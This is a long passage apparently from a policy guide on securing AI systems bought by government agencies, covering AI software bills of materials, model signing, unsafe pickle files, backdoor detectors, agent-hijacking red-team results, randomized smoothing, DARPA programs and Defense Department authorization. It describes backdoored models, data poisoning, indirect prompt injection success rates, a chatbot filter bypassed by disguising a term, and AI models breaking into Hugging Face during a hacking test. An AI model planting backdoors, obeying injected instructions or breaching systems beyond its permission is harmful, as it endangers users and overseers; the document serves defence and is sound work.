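In May 2026, CISA and its counterparts in the other G7 countries listed 50 fields, in seven groups, that a software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI should contain (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). The AI fields are voluntary. They supplement the fields for ordinary software, which CISA and its partners updated that July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026).

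| Group | Fields | What a buyer could do with them |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, version, format name, format version, author's signature, tool name, tool version, generation context, timestamp, dependency relationship | Check who wrote the list, whether anyone has altered it and whether it is out of date |
| Whole system | Name, components, producer, version, timestamp, data flow, data usage, input and output properties, intended application area | Find outside services that would receive claimants' data, and see whether the maker intended this use |
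| Models | Name, identifier, version, timestamp, producer, description, hash value, hash algorithm, properties, input and output properties, training properties, license, external references | Match the hash to the downloaded file and trace the models it came from |
| Datasets | Name, description, content, identifier, hash, provenance, statistical properties, sensitivity, dependency relationship, license | Look up a source that somebody later finds to be poisoned, and see whether the model learned from private records |
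| Infrastructure | Software, hardware | Find out which systems need a patch when a library has a flaw |
| Security | Controls, compliance, cybersecurity policy information, vulnerability references | Ask for the test results behind each claimed defense and look up known flaws |
| Performance | Security metrics, operational indicators | Write minimum levels into the contract |

The model description is probably the most useful field for choosing a supplier, because it covers the earlier models it derives from, including any whose answers the maker used as training data. But the supplier could leave one out, and the author's signature on the list shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true.

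A buyer may also learn very little from a complete list. An author without access to the model file may enter "unknown" for its hash, and several other fields accept a link to the maker's own documentation. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group itself warns that a bill of materials is not enough unless buyers connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners. The group also considered a field for how much a system decides on its own, but left it out. The omission is unfortunate because a backdoor is far more dangerous in a model that can approve claims than in one that summarizes them.

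WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing center, passed the guidance on to utilities in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026), noting that such lists help security teams manage vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. Many small utilities have no security team, so they would benefit more if a group like WaterISAC collected the lists and told each utility when a flaw affected it.

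### Hashes and signatures

After downloading the model, the agency has to confirm that it received the files the maker released. It does this with hashes, as the drone company did with its public images. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a hash of 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello", which differs by one byte, begins with 185f8db3.

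A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, is about 16 gigabytes. Suppose one of the weights is 0.5, which a common 16-bit format stores as the bytes 38 and 00. If somebody changes the 00 to 01, the weight becomes about 0.5005. No user would notice a difference in the model's answers, but about half of the 256 bits in the file's hash would change and the comparison would fail.

A hash mismatch does not show what changed or why, so a faulty download looks the same as an attack. The agency should download the file again and, if the hashes still do not match, contact the model's maker.

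As with datasets, a hash is not enough if an intruder can replace it along with the file, so the agency should also check the maker's digital signature. The maker creates the signature from the file's hash and a private key, and the agency uses the corresponding public key to check whether the signature matches the file it received.

Such a swap is a realistic danger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during a test of their hacking ability. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that investigators found no altered public models. If the intruders had replaced one of those models, checking the maker's signature would have caught it.

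#### The model-signing standard

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for signing these files together, from an industry group called the Open Source Security Foundation. The signing program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, and signs the manifest. If the maker signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the current weights with an old tokenizer that had a genuine signature. The signature is stored in its own file, so makers don't have to repackage their models.

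NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way. IBM signs some of its Granite models and tells users to confirm that the signature belongs to a specific IBM email address. Anyone can sign a model, so a valid signature is of little use until the buyer knows who signed the model.

The standard lets makers choose how to prove their identity. Some use certificates from an established authority, while others use a bare key with no name attached. With a bare key, the agency has to get the public key from the maker by a route that an attacker doesn't control. Makers can also sign through Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online account, but the signature is then only as trustworthy as that account is secure.

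### Files that run code

The agency should scan model files before opening them, because some can run code as soon as a program loads them. The main risk is pickle, a file format built into Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved data, and these can tell the computer to run a named function. A model file normally needs only harmless functions, such as one that arranges numbers in a grid, but an attacker can name a function that runs commands instead. Those commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

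The security company JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on the public site Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider remote control of any computer that loaded it. According to news reports cited in *ShadowPickle* (2026), such models were discovered in early 2024, and in another case in February 2025, attackers used broken pickle files to avoid detection. Hugging Face scans pickle files against lists of allowed and forbidden functions, but *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) points out that such lists are bound to be incomplete.

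Buyers can use a stricter loader that accepts only a short list of functions needed to load weights, but some legitimate models need other functions. *PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 Hugging Face repositories with pickled models and found that 219 (15%) contained models the strict loader rejects. A team that needs one of those models may be tempted to turn the protection off.

A better solution is a format that cannot hold instructions. Safetensors, the best-known one, stores only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so the loader has nothing to run. NIST mentions safer formats only as something to "consider", under a task with "low" priority, which seems too weak. Changing the format takes a maker little effort and removes a class of attack for every customer. CISA asked for something very similar when it urged software makers to change programming languages.

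A download can be unsafe even when its weights file is safe, because models sometimes come with arbitrary code as well as weights (Google, 2025). The agency should have someone review that code, and should first open the model on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or claimants' records.

### Keeping the approved copy

After these checks, the agency needs to keep the model unaltered from the version staff approved. NIST recommends limiting who can access the weights and suggests further protection in proportion to the risk, such as encryption or requiring more than one person to approve a change. It also suggests that organizations consider preventing all human access to the weights.

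The agency will probably alter the model before using it. It might compress the weights so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Compression changes nearly every byte, so the maker's signature no longer matches. The agency should verify the original, do the compression itself and sign the result with its own key. If it downloads a version compressed by a stranger, it can at most verify the stranger's signature.

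Every time a server loads the model, a program should recalculate the hashes, compare them with the agency's signed list and block the model from starting if any differ. This takes less than a minute for 16 gigabytes on a typical server. The program has to check the same copy it loads, or an intruder could swap the files between the check and loading. It should also check the settings and any adapters, which are small add-on files that change how a model behaves. The check can't detect changes made after the model is in memory or prevent theft of the weights.

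### Backdoors that pass every check

All of these checks compare the model with what its maker released. If somebody planted a backdoor before the maker signed the model, the signature will be valid and the hashes will match. A malware scan will also find nothing, because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights. An employee of the maker or an outsider who poisoned the training data could plant such a backdoor.

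Nobody has publicly confirmed a malicious backdoor in the weights of a released model, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, published in August 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, since few buyers check for backdoors and the tools for detecting them are unreliable. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed that such a model can circulate. It altered an open model to state a chosen falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The altered model still performed normally on standard tests.

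#### How detectors work

In 2020, IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm, started a program called TrojAI to detect backdoors in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main detection methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast but works best on small models, especially when the tester has clean models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that triggers the backdoor. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the more successful method in the program's competitions.

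Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the possible inputs are so numerous and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Yet one of their own teams built a scanner, BAIT, that did very well on language models. It looks for a sentence that the model completes with near certainty once it has the first word, whatever the prompt. On 125 models, about half of them with backdoors, BAIT scored 0.98, while older methods averaged 0.61. A score of 1 means that every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. These findings are compatible because BAIT relies on the attacker having chosen a fixed sentence, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly faulty code has no such sentence.

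A scanner described in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) relies on models' tendency to memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor. It prompts the model to repeat some of these examples, then searches them for likely triggers. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files and works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response. It can also fail if the model doesn't repeat the right examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, random sampling from a model with a subtle backdoor involving Harry Potter produced only one related output in 512.

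Other researchers have used AI to inspect the weights. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector, then tested it on models whose weights they had edited directly. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how further training had changed a small model, along with a description of what the training was meant to do. *EntropyScan* (2026) checks models that handle both images and text for unusual patterns in how they attend to an image.

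| Source | Models tested | Backdoored models caught | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, on Microsoft's scanner | Language models | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Language models with edited weights | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Bulut | Small language models, fully retrained | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) |
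| *EntropyScan* | 192 vision-language models | 97.3% | None |

#### What the rates mean for a buyer

Suppose the benefits agency thinks there is a 1% chance that its model has the kind of backdoor that Zeng and colleagues' detector looks for. If the detector finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If it raises an alarm, the chance rises only to about 9%, so most alarms would be false. The agency can tolerate false alarms because it can pick another model. But a site that scanned a million clean models would get about 97,000 of them.

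The false alarm rates may not hold up outside the laboratory. Microsoft's perfect score on 13 clean models is weak evidence of a low rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) caught every backdoor in the study but also flagged two of six clean models in one test. Both false alarms came from models trained with a different setting. The researchers fixed the problem, but a buyer usually doesn't know what settings a supplier used. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labeled clean models "suspicious" because it found oddities it couldn't tie to any harmful action.

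Detection rates can also drop sharply when the attack changes. Bulut's method detected none of 48 backdoored adapters, and none of 12 models in which the backdoor changed a single character of a web address. Nobody in that study tried to evade the detector, though a competent attacker would.

Stronger AI reviewers do not yet solve the problem. Bulut reports an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra caught 73% of 114 tampered models and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 56%. Of 103 untouched models, Claude wrongly flagged two and GPT-6 Astra only one, but GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so an agency could hardly use its reviews to approve a model.

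A simpler method did better in Bulut's study. A program ran the original model and the retrained version on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that retraining had made more likely. With this list, the same AI reviewer caught 46 of 47 fully retrained models and 41 of 48 adapters. The method requires a trusted copy of the original model, which is another reason for buyers to insist that suppliers name their base model.

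If a scan finds a backdoor, the agency should discard the model rather than try to repair it, because Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. They also found that models can develop similar weaknesses by accident when they learn a false shortcut from their training data. A scanner may therefore flag a model that nobody tampered with. The agency should still be wary of that model, since an attacker can exploit an accidental weakness too.

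### What a supplier can truthfully certify

Buyers can't reliably find backdoors themselves, so they depend on what suppliers tell them. The NSA and its partners advise caution about a model that comes without its developer's assurance that the training set contained no known compromised data.

As with datasets, a supplier can truthfully sign this without ever having looked for poison. The word "known" has to stay if the supplier trained on web data, because NIST acknowledges that the provenance of data is not always known, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. A company that has retrained another firm's model can vouch only for the data it added. A supplier would have the best case for an unqualified promise if it had trained a simple model on a single utility's sensor readings and could account for each reading.

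A more useful certificate would contain facts that the supplier can check. It could list the data sources, the share of the data whose origin the supplier can't establish, the scans the supplier ran and their results, and the hash of the delivered model. The supplier could also promise to notify buyers within a set number of days if it later discovers poisoned data. An honest supplier could sign all of this, and such specific statements would give the government a clearer case under the False Claims Act if a contractor lied.

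NIST suggests that buyers and suppliers agree on who is responsible for each security practice and how each party will show that it has complied. This works only when there is a contract. If the benefits agency downloads a free model, nobody is obliged to give it a certificate. It could get the same model through a contractor willing to sign one, but the contractor would probably know no more than the agency about the original training data.

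## Testing resistance to attack

A valid signature shows that the benefits agency has the model its maker released, but not how that model behaves under attack. To find out, the agency has to attack the model or rely on someone who has. A vendor's claim that its product is "adversarially resilient" means little until the vendor says which attacks its testers tried, how often those attacks succeeded, and whether the testers knew about the defenses.

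In a useful test, testers state what the attacker can see and change, choose how to measure resistance, attack with methods adapted to the system's defenses, and test again after each change to the system.

### Describing the attacker

An enemy who wants to hide a truck from the drone company's vehicle detector can paint the truck or throw a patterned sheet over it, but can't edit the video inside the drone. The enemy probably doesn't have the model's weights, but may know which public model the company started from. Vassilev and colleagues call an attacker with this kind of partial knowledge "gray-box".

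Keeping the weights secret gives the company only limited protection. An attacker can train a substitute model, find an input that fools it, and try the same input on the real one. This often works because different models learn similar boundaries between categories such as trucks and bushes. An attacker who can query the real model typically needs fewer than 1,000 queries to fool it.

The company should therefore give some testers the weights and a description of every defense, and give others only what the enemy would have. If even the well-informed testers fail, that is good evidence of resistance. If only they succeed, the company has found a weakness but may have some time to fix it.

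Testers should try crude attacks too, because a test plan made up entirely of sophisticated ones might miss simple methods that real attackers use. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing websites. Among 4,600 pages that had left the model uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping and blurring, without mathematical optimization.

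The likely attacker of the benefits agency's summarizer is a claimant, who can write anything in a claim but can't see the agency's instructions to the model. The agency should still let some testers read those instructions, because an attacker might get them through a leak.

### Choosing a measure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. Testers have to decide beforehand what counts as a success. For the summarizer, a success might be making it leave out a fact that would defeat the claim, or making it reveal another claimant's records. The agency should count these separately because the harms are so different.

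They also need to measure accuracy on normal inputs. A detector that labels every object a truck will never miss a truck, even one painted to fool it, but it will mislabel everything else. Practical defenses have a milder version of this problem. Adversarial training, for example, which adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data, usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs.

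### Adapting the attacks and testing again

A defense may stop every published attack only because its designers built it with those attacks in mind. Vassilev and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defenses by designing attacks for each one. People who propose a defense should try hard to break it themselves, but this takes time and they have little incentive to succeed.

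A test result applies to one version of a system on one date. It can go out of date when a developer trains the model further or somebody finds a new attack. If the benefits agency compresses the model, the lower precision can make it easier to attack. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can prepare a model that looks harmless until somebody compresses it. The agency should therefore test the compressed copy and record its hash with the results.

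### Benchmarks, red teams and proofs

| Method | What testers do | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run a fixed set of known attacks | The system resists those attacks | Attacks that are newer or made for this system |
| Expert red team | Search for new attacks on this system | These people found little with the time and access they had | Attacks that more patient, better-funded or luckier people would find |
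| Mathematical guarantee | Prove that no change within a stated limit can alter the answer | No attack within the limit works, even one nobody has thought of | Every attack outside the limit |

Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, so they suit routine testing after each update. A red team, a group authorized to imitate an adversary, costs more and is better reserved for new systems and major changes. Neither method replaces scanning for backdoors.

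Red teams can also test the wrong things. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that the practice has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models and neglects how models, users and their surroundings interact. At the benefits agency, a test of the model alone would not show whether staff notice when a summary omits something, or whether the program that converts claimants' scanned letters into text passes along words no human reader can see.

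### The January 2025 agent-hijacking tests

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI and then CAISSI, tested the same model with a benchmark and a red team. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the tests, which used agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was one of the best at resisting "agent hijacking", the institute's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

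The benchmark was AgentDojo, from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates an agent using tools in an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task from its user and then encounters data containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. Institute staff fixed bugs in the benchmark and added attacks meant to make the agent run an untrusted program, steal data in bulk or send personalized phishing messages. All three kinds of attack frequently succeeded.

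The institute then organized a red team with its British counterpart. The team developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on others it had held back, to avoid inflating the result by tailoring attacks to particular tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one, and the new attacks also worked in the other three settings. An agency that relied on the benchmark would have greatly underestimated how often a prepared attacker could hijack its agent.

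The testers also looked at five attacker tasks individually, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Data theft had a low success rate, though a single theft could do more damage than many harmless emails. Running a malicious program was easy and dangerous, so defenders should probably address it first.

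Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the testers also tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate, counting an attack as successful if any try worked, rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, almost all the attacks would have worked at least once. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks failed on nearly every try while others succeeded within a few, which is another reason to distrust the average.

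### What a clean result proves

Suppose the benefits agency's testers make 300 attempts to hijack the summarizer and all of them fail. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. A system that fails once in every hundred attacks would pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). At the usual 95% confidence level, 300 failed attempts rule out only success rates above about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

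An attack that succeeds only 1% of the time is still a risk because an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A criminal who sent one hostile document to each of 100 offices might not attract the attention that one claimant filing 100 claims would.

Both calculations depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. A filter that blocks an attack once will probably block the next 99 copies, so the attacker's true chance of success could be well below 63%. The testers' evidence is also weaker, because 300 rewordings of one idea are closer to one test than to 300. Both calculations also assume that the testers' attacks are as good as a real attacker's, and the jump from 11% to 81% shows how wrong that assumption can be.

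### The public competition

CAISI's later work includes the tests of DeepSeek's models described earlier and a much larger red-teaming exercise. The security company Gray Swan ran the exercise as a public competition, with support from CAISI, its British counterpart and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In 32 of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and kept any sign of it out of its final reply to the user. In seven others, the organizers checked only the harmful action, and in the remaining two they checked only the reply.

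Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At those rates, an attacker making 100 independent tries would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once against the best model and would almost certainly succeed against the worst. Successes kept accumulating steadily, which suggests that participants would have found many more in a longer competition.

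These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see how the agent responded to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted about 68,000. Successes made up 3% of all attempts but 13% of submissions, so a vendor and a critic could quote very different rates from the same data.

Participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could read the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which a real attacker would usually have to discover. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to an attacker who gets a single turn, but that is too strong, since better attackers with the same access might succeed more often. The researchers also turned off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fairer, so a buyer who leaves it on may see different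 rates.

The comparison between models is probably more useful than any single rate, although participants didn't spread their effort evenly. More capable models were not reliably safer. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A tester with limited time should therefore collect attacks that worked on the most resistant models.

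Most agencies can't easily get these attacks. The organizers published only 95 successful ones, which all worked against Alibaba's Qwen but not against any closed model. They gave the full set to CAISI and its British counterpart, so CAISI may be able to test a model for another agency much more severely than that agency could alone.

The 13 models are about a year old, so a buyer should ask for newer results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week bug bounty, which pays people to attack agents in the software that companies deploy. The bounty partly addresses Majumdar and colleagues' complaint about testing models in isolation.

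### Randomized smoothing

Red teams can find failures in a system, but they can't prove that it will never fail. For some image models, mathematical methods can prove this within a limit. The best-known method for large models is *randomized smoothing*, which Vassilev and colleagues credit to Lecuyer and colleagues, with improvements by Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose the drone company wants to classify an image of a truck. A program makes thousands of copies, adds different random noise to every pixel of each copy, has the model classify them all, and takes the majority answer. If an enemy has altered the image by much less than the noise does, the noisy copies of the altered image will look much like noisy copies of the original. The vote can then shift only slightly. Cohen and colleagues proved how large an alteration must be before it could change the winner:

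R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

- R is the *certified radius*. No alteration smaller than R can change the majority answer. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.
- σ is the standard deviation of the noise, which is normally distributed (a bell curve).
- pA is the probability that the model gives the winning answer on a noisy copy.
- pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up.
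- Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations above or below the average.

If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

That is a small alteration. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the image is 224 pixels square, with red, green and blue values for each pixel. An attacker who changed every value equally would reach the limit at less than 0.002 per value, under half a step on the usual 256-step scale. Changing the three color values of a single pixel by 0.5 each makes an alteration of 0.87, which is outside the radius. The guarantee therefore does not cover a patterned sheet over the truck, the attack that the company has most reason to fear.

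Adding more noise doesn't necessarily help. If the company doubled σ to 1 and the vote fell to 70% against 30% because the truck was harder to recognize, the radius would shrink to about 0.52. The program estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so even with cautious estimates there is a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. Some images get no guarantee, and thousands of runs per image would be too slow for most live video.

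Formal verification, another way to get a guarantee, uses logic to prove that a network's output stays within bounds for every input in a given range. It is expensive and doesn't yet scale to large models. But a water utility's chlorine model might be small enough for an engineer to prove that no combination of plausible sensor readings leads to a dangerous dose. The proof would not cover a false but plausible reading, but it could be more useful than many of the tests a small utility could afford.

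#### Why language models are harder

Smoothing relies on small numerical changes that leave a picture's meaning intact. Text has no obvious equivalent, because words can't be adjusted by small amounts. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it. In one attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a chatbot blocked a request containing a forbidden term but gave a harmful answer to the same request when the term was disguised.

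Prompt injection also involves large changes. An attacker may add whole paragraphs to a document, and a guarantee that covered any added paragraph would have to cover nearly every possible document. Votes are also difficult to count, since two correct summaries of the same claim can share few sentences. SmoothLLM adapts the idea by randomly altering a prompt several times and combining the answers, which multiplies the computation needed and may make the answers worse.

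### DARPA's programs

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research, has run one program on defending AI systems against deceptive inputs and begun another on attacking AI systems under battlefield conditions.

#### GARD

The first program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), aimed to replace defenses that worked against one attack with defenses that worked against many. DARPA's *GARD* page lists four resources that the researchers released. Armory is a platform for running the same attacks on different defenses. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defenses that began outside the program. APRICOT is a set of images for studying physical patches that fool object detectors. The fourth is Google's collection of "test dummies", which are defenses with known faults that researchers can practice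 on. DARPA (2021) explained that developers often believed a defense would stop a range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it.

GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the program had built state-of-the-art defenses against physical attacks and added noise. Those defenses may have been the best available, but a year later Vassilev and colleagues still described resisting evasion without losing accuracy as an open problem. GARD's tools for testing defenses may be more useful than the defenses themselves.

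#### SABER

DARPA started its second program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), because most of the evidence on attacks came from laboratories. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that laboratory researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so their results may not hold in military operations. Attacks could be less effective in the field, or more effective. Dust and distance might ruin a carefully printed patch, but an enemy might also combine it with radio jamming or an intrusion into the drone's data link. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the program, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and neglected sensors, data links and the environment.

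SABER is meant to build a model red team and try it on existing military systems. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out a 24-month schedule with two nine-month exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail its mission. Each exercise has four experiments, and DARPA scores the red team on this formula:

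R = 1/(θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

Here R is the red team's effectiveness, not a certified radius. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the three θ weights add up to 1. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle from 10 miles an hour to 4, so P is 0.4. If T is 0.5 and C is 0.3, R is 2.5.

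DARPA wants R to rise 20% above its starting value by the third experiment and 40% by the fourth. If the team in this example prepared the same attack faster and cut T to 0.2, R would rise by a third even though the vehicle was no slower. R is a sensible measure of a red team, since an attack that can be prepared quickly is more dangerous than one that takes longer. But a commander who wants to know whether the vehicle will arrive needs to see P separately.

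Web searches in December 2026 found SABER contracts but no published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February, and Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Bastian's schedule allows four months of preparation before the ground exercise, so if the work began with the February award, that exercise would end around March 2027. Parts of the program are classified, and DARPA may never publish the most useful findings. DARPA's *SABER* page still describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

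DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the program to discriminative AI, which sorts or recognizes things, and excludes language models. Good results from the exercises could help the drone company but would provide little information about the commercial language models that the Pentagon is putting on classified networks.

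### The limits of known defenses

When NIST announced an earlier edition of its attack catalogue, it said that developers had "no foolproof defense". The 2025 edition gives theoretical reasons to doubt that one will be found soon. Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly, so adding a separate detector doesn't make the problem easier. Other researchers proved that no model-based filter can block every forbidden output. Another result is that if a language model has any chance of behaving in some unwanted way, there are prompts that will bring out that behavior, so training that makes it rare without removing it leaves the model open to attack.

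These proofs don't show how hard such a prompt is to find. Vassilev and colleagues argue that testing is still worthwhile because it can close off many attacks and make the rest too difficult for some attackers. But they advise organizations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures "beyond adversarial testing".

The benefits agency should therefore assume that some claimant will eventually hijack the summarizer, and limit what the summarizer can reach. The agency should also give the authorizing official the attack success rate for each kind of harm, the number of attempts and a description of what the testers knew. A "pass" alone wouldn't show whether a skilled red team had spent a week attacking the system or someone had spent an afternoon running an old benchmark.

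## Getting an AI system authorized in a federal agency

Before a federal agency uses an AI system, an authorizing official has to weigh the test results and other security evidence and formally accept the remaining risk. This decision is called an authorization to operate (ATO). The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, issued in July 2024 and revised on July 14, 2025, gives the most detailed public instructions for reaching it.

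The guide divides an AI system into the model and the *infrastructure layer*, meaning the servers, storage and networks that host it. The infrastructure needs a full ATO. The model goes through a lighter process called "Assess Only", in which the model's team gathers security evidence and adds it to the infrastructure's package. The official then decides on the whole package. NIST is writing AI-specific advice that civilian agencies can use, but has published only early drafts.

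### Building the package

Suppose the Army wants to run the drone company's vehicle classifier on a Defense Department cloud. It first rates the system low, moderate or high for confidentiality, integrity and availability, based on how much harm losing each would cause. Higher ratings require more security controls. The footage is sensitive but unclassified, so confidentiality might be moderate. Integrity should be high, because someone who tampered with the model could make it miss enemy vehicles or label a school bus as a missile launcher. Availability might be moderate, since analysts could search the footage themselves if the classifier failed.

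The ratings can change, so the department recommends that owners review the system's output and reconsider the ratings at least each time the system comes up for reauthorization. One picture of a road may reveal little, but a year's list of every vehicle the Army found there could reveal which places the Army watches.

The Army then needs an ATO for the infrastructure. FedRAMP, the government's standard security review for cloud products, qualifies a service to hold only public information for the department. A service that handles sensitive footage must meet extra controls, which the department calls Impact Level 4. If the cloud already has that approval, the Army's official can build on it instead of assessing the provider's security from scratch. The footage comes from a separate system, so the Army also needs a written agreement about the connection. The agreement helps network defenders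 recognize the model's traffic, which they might otherwise mistake for an intrusion.

The model's team collects evidence on where the model came from, how the company trained it, what has changed since, and how it performed in scans and security tests. The team also adds a software bill of materials, which the Department of Defense bases on a 2022 White House budget office memorandum about secure software development. The budget office has since dropped that memorandum's attestation requirement, so the Army should require the bill of materials in its contract.

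Because the authorization to operate (ATO) covers the infrastructure, adding another model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new one. The team still has to assess the new model, and the authorizing official can require a new authorization if the risk has changed. Keeping the existing ATO makes sense for an improved version of the same classifier, but an agent that could redirect the drone would be a much bigger change, even on the same servers.

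### Choosing controls

The guide's Appendix B lists threats and recommended controls for the design, development, deployment and monitoring stages. The controls have the same numbers as in NIST's SP 800-53. The department gives five of them as examples for protecting a model during development.

| Control | What it asks for | What it could mean for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| SI-7, integrity | Tools that detect unauthorized changes to software or data, and a response when they find one | Compare the weights' hash with the approved copy's whenever a server loads them |
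| SA-11(1), static code analysis | The developer runs a tool that searches source code for common flaws, and documents the results | Find code that opens unsafe model files |
| SR-8, notification agreements | Suppliers agree to tell the customer about compromises in the supply chain | The company warns the Army if it learns that somebody poisoned its public images |
| AU-6, audit review | Staff regularly review logs for unusual activity and report what they find | Notice that an employee copied the weights at 3 a.m. |
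| SI-4, monitoring | Staff watch the system for attacks and unauthorized use | Notice an account that submits thousands of nearly identical images, perhaps to find one that fools the model |

All five controls come from ordinary computer security, and some fit a model better than others. SI-7 works well because a hash can verify weights as easily as code. The static code analysis in SA-11(1) can't find a backdoor in the weights because it examines only source code.

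In the development table, the row for SI-7(1), "Integrity Checks", has an X under "AI Models" and nothing under "Infrastructure Layer". SI is the family of controls on system and information integrity, 7 is the control, and (1) is an enhancement, an optional addition that adds checks at set times, such as startup. The X means that the department recommends the enhancement for models. The row for SI-7 itself has an X in both columns, so the department still recommends integrity checks for servers.

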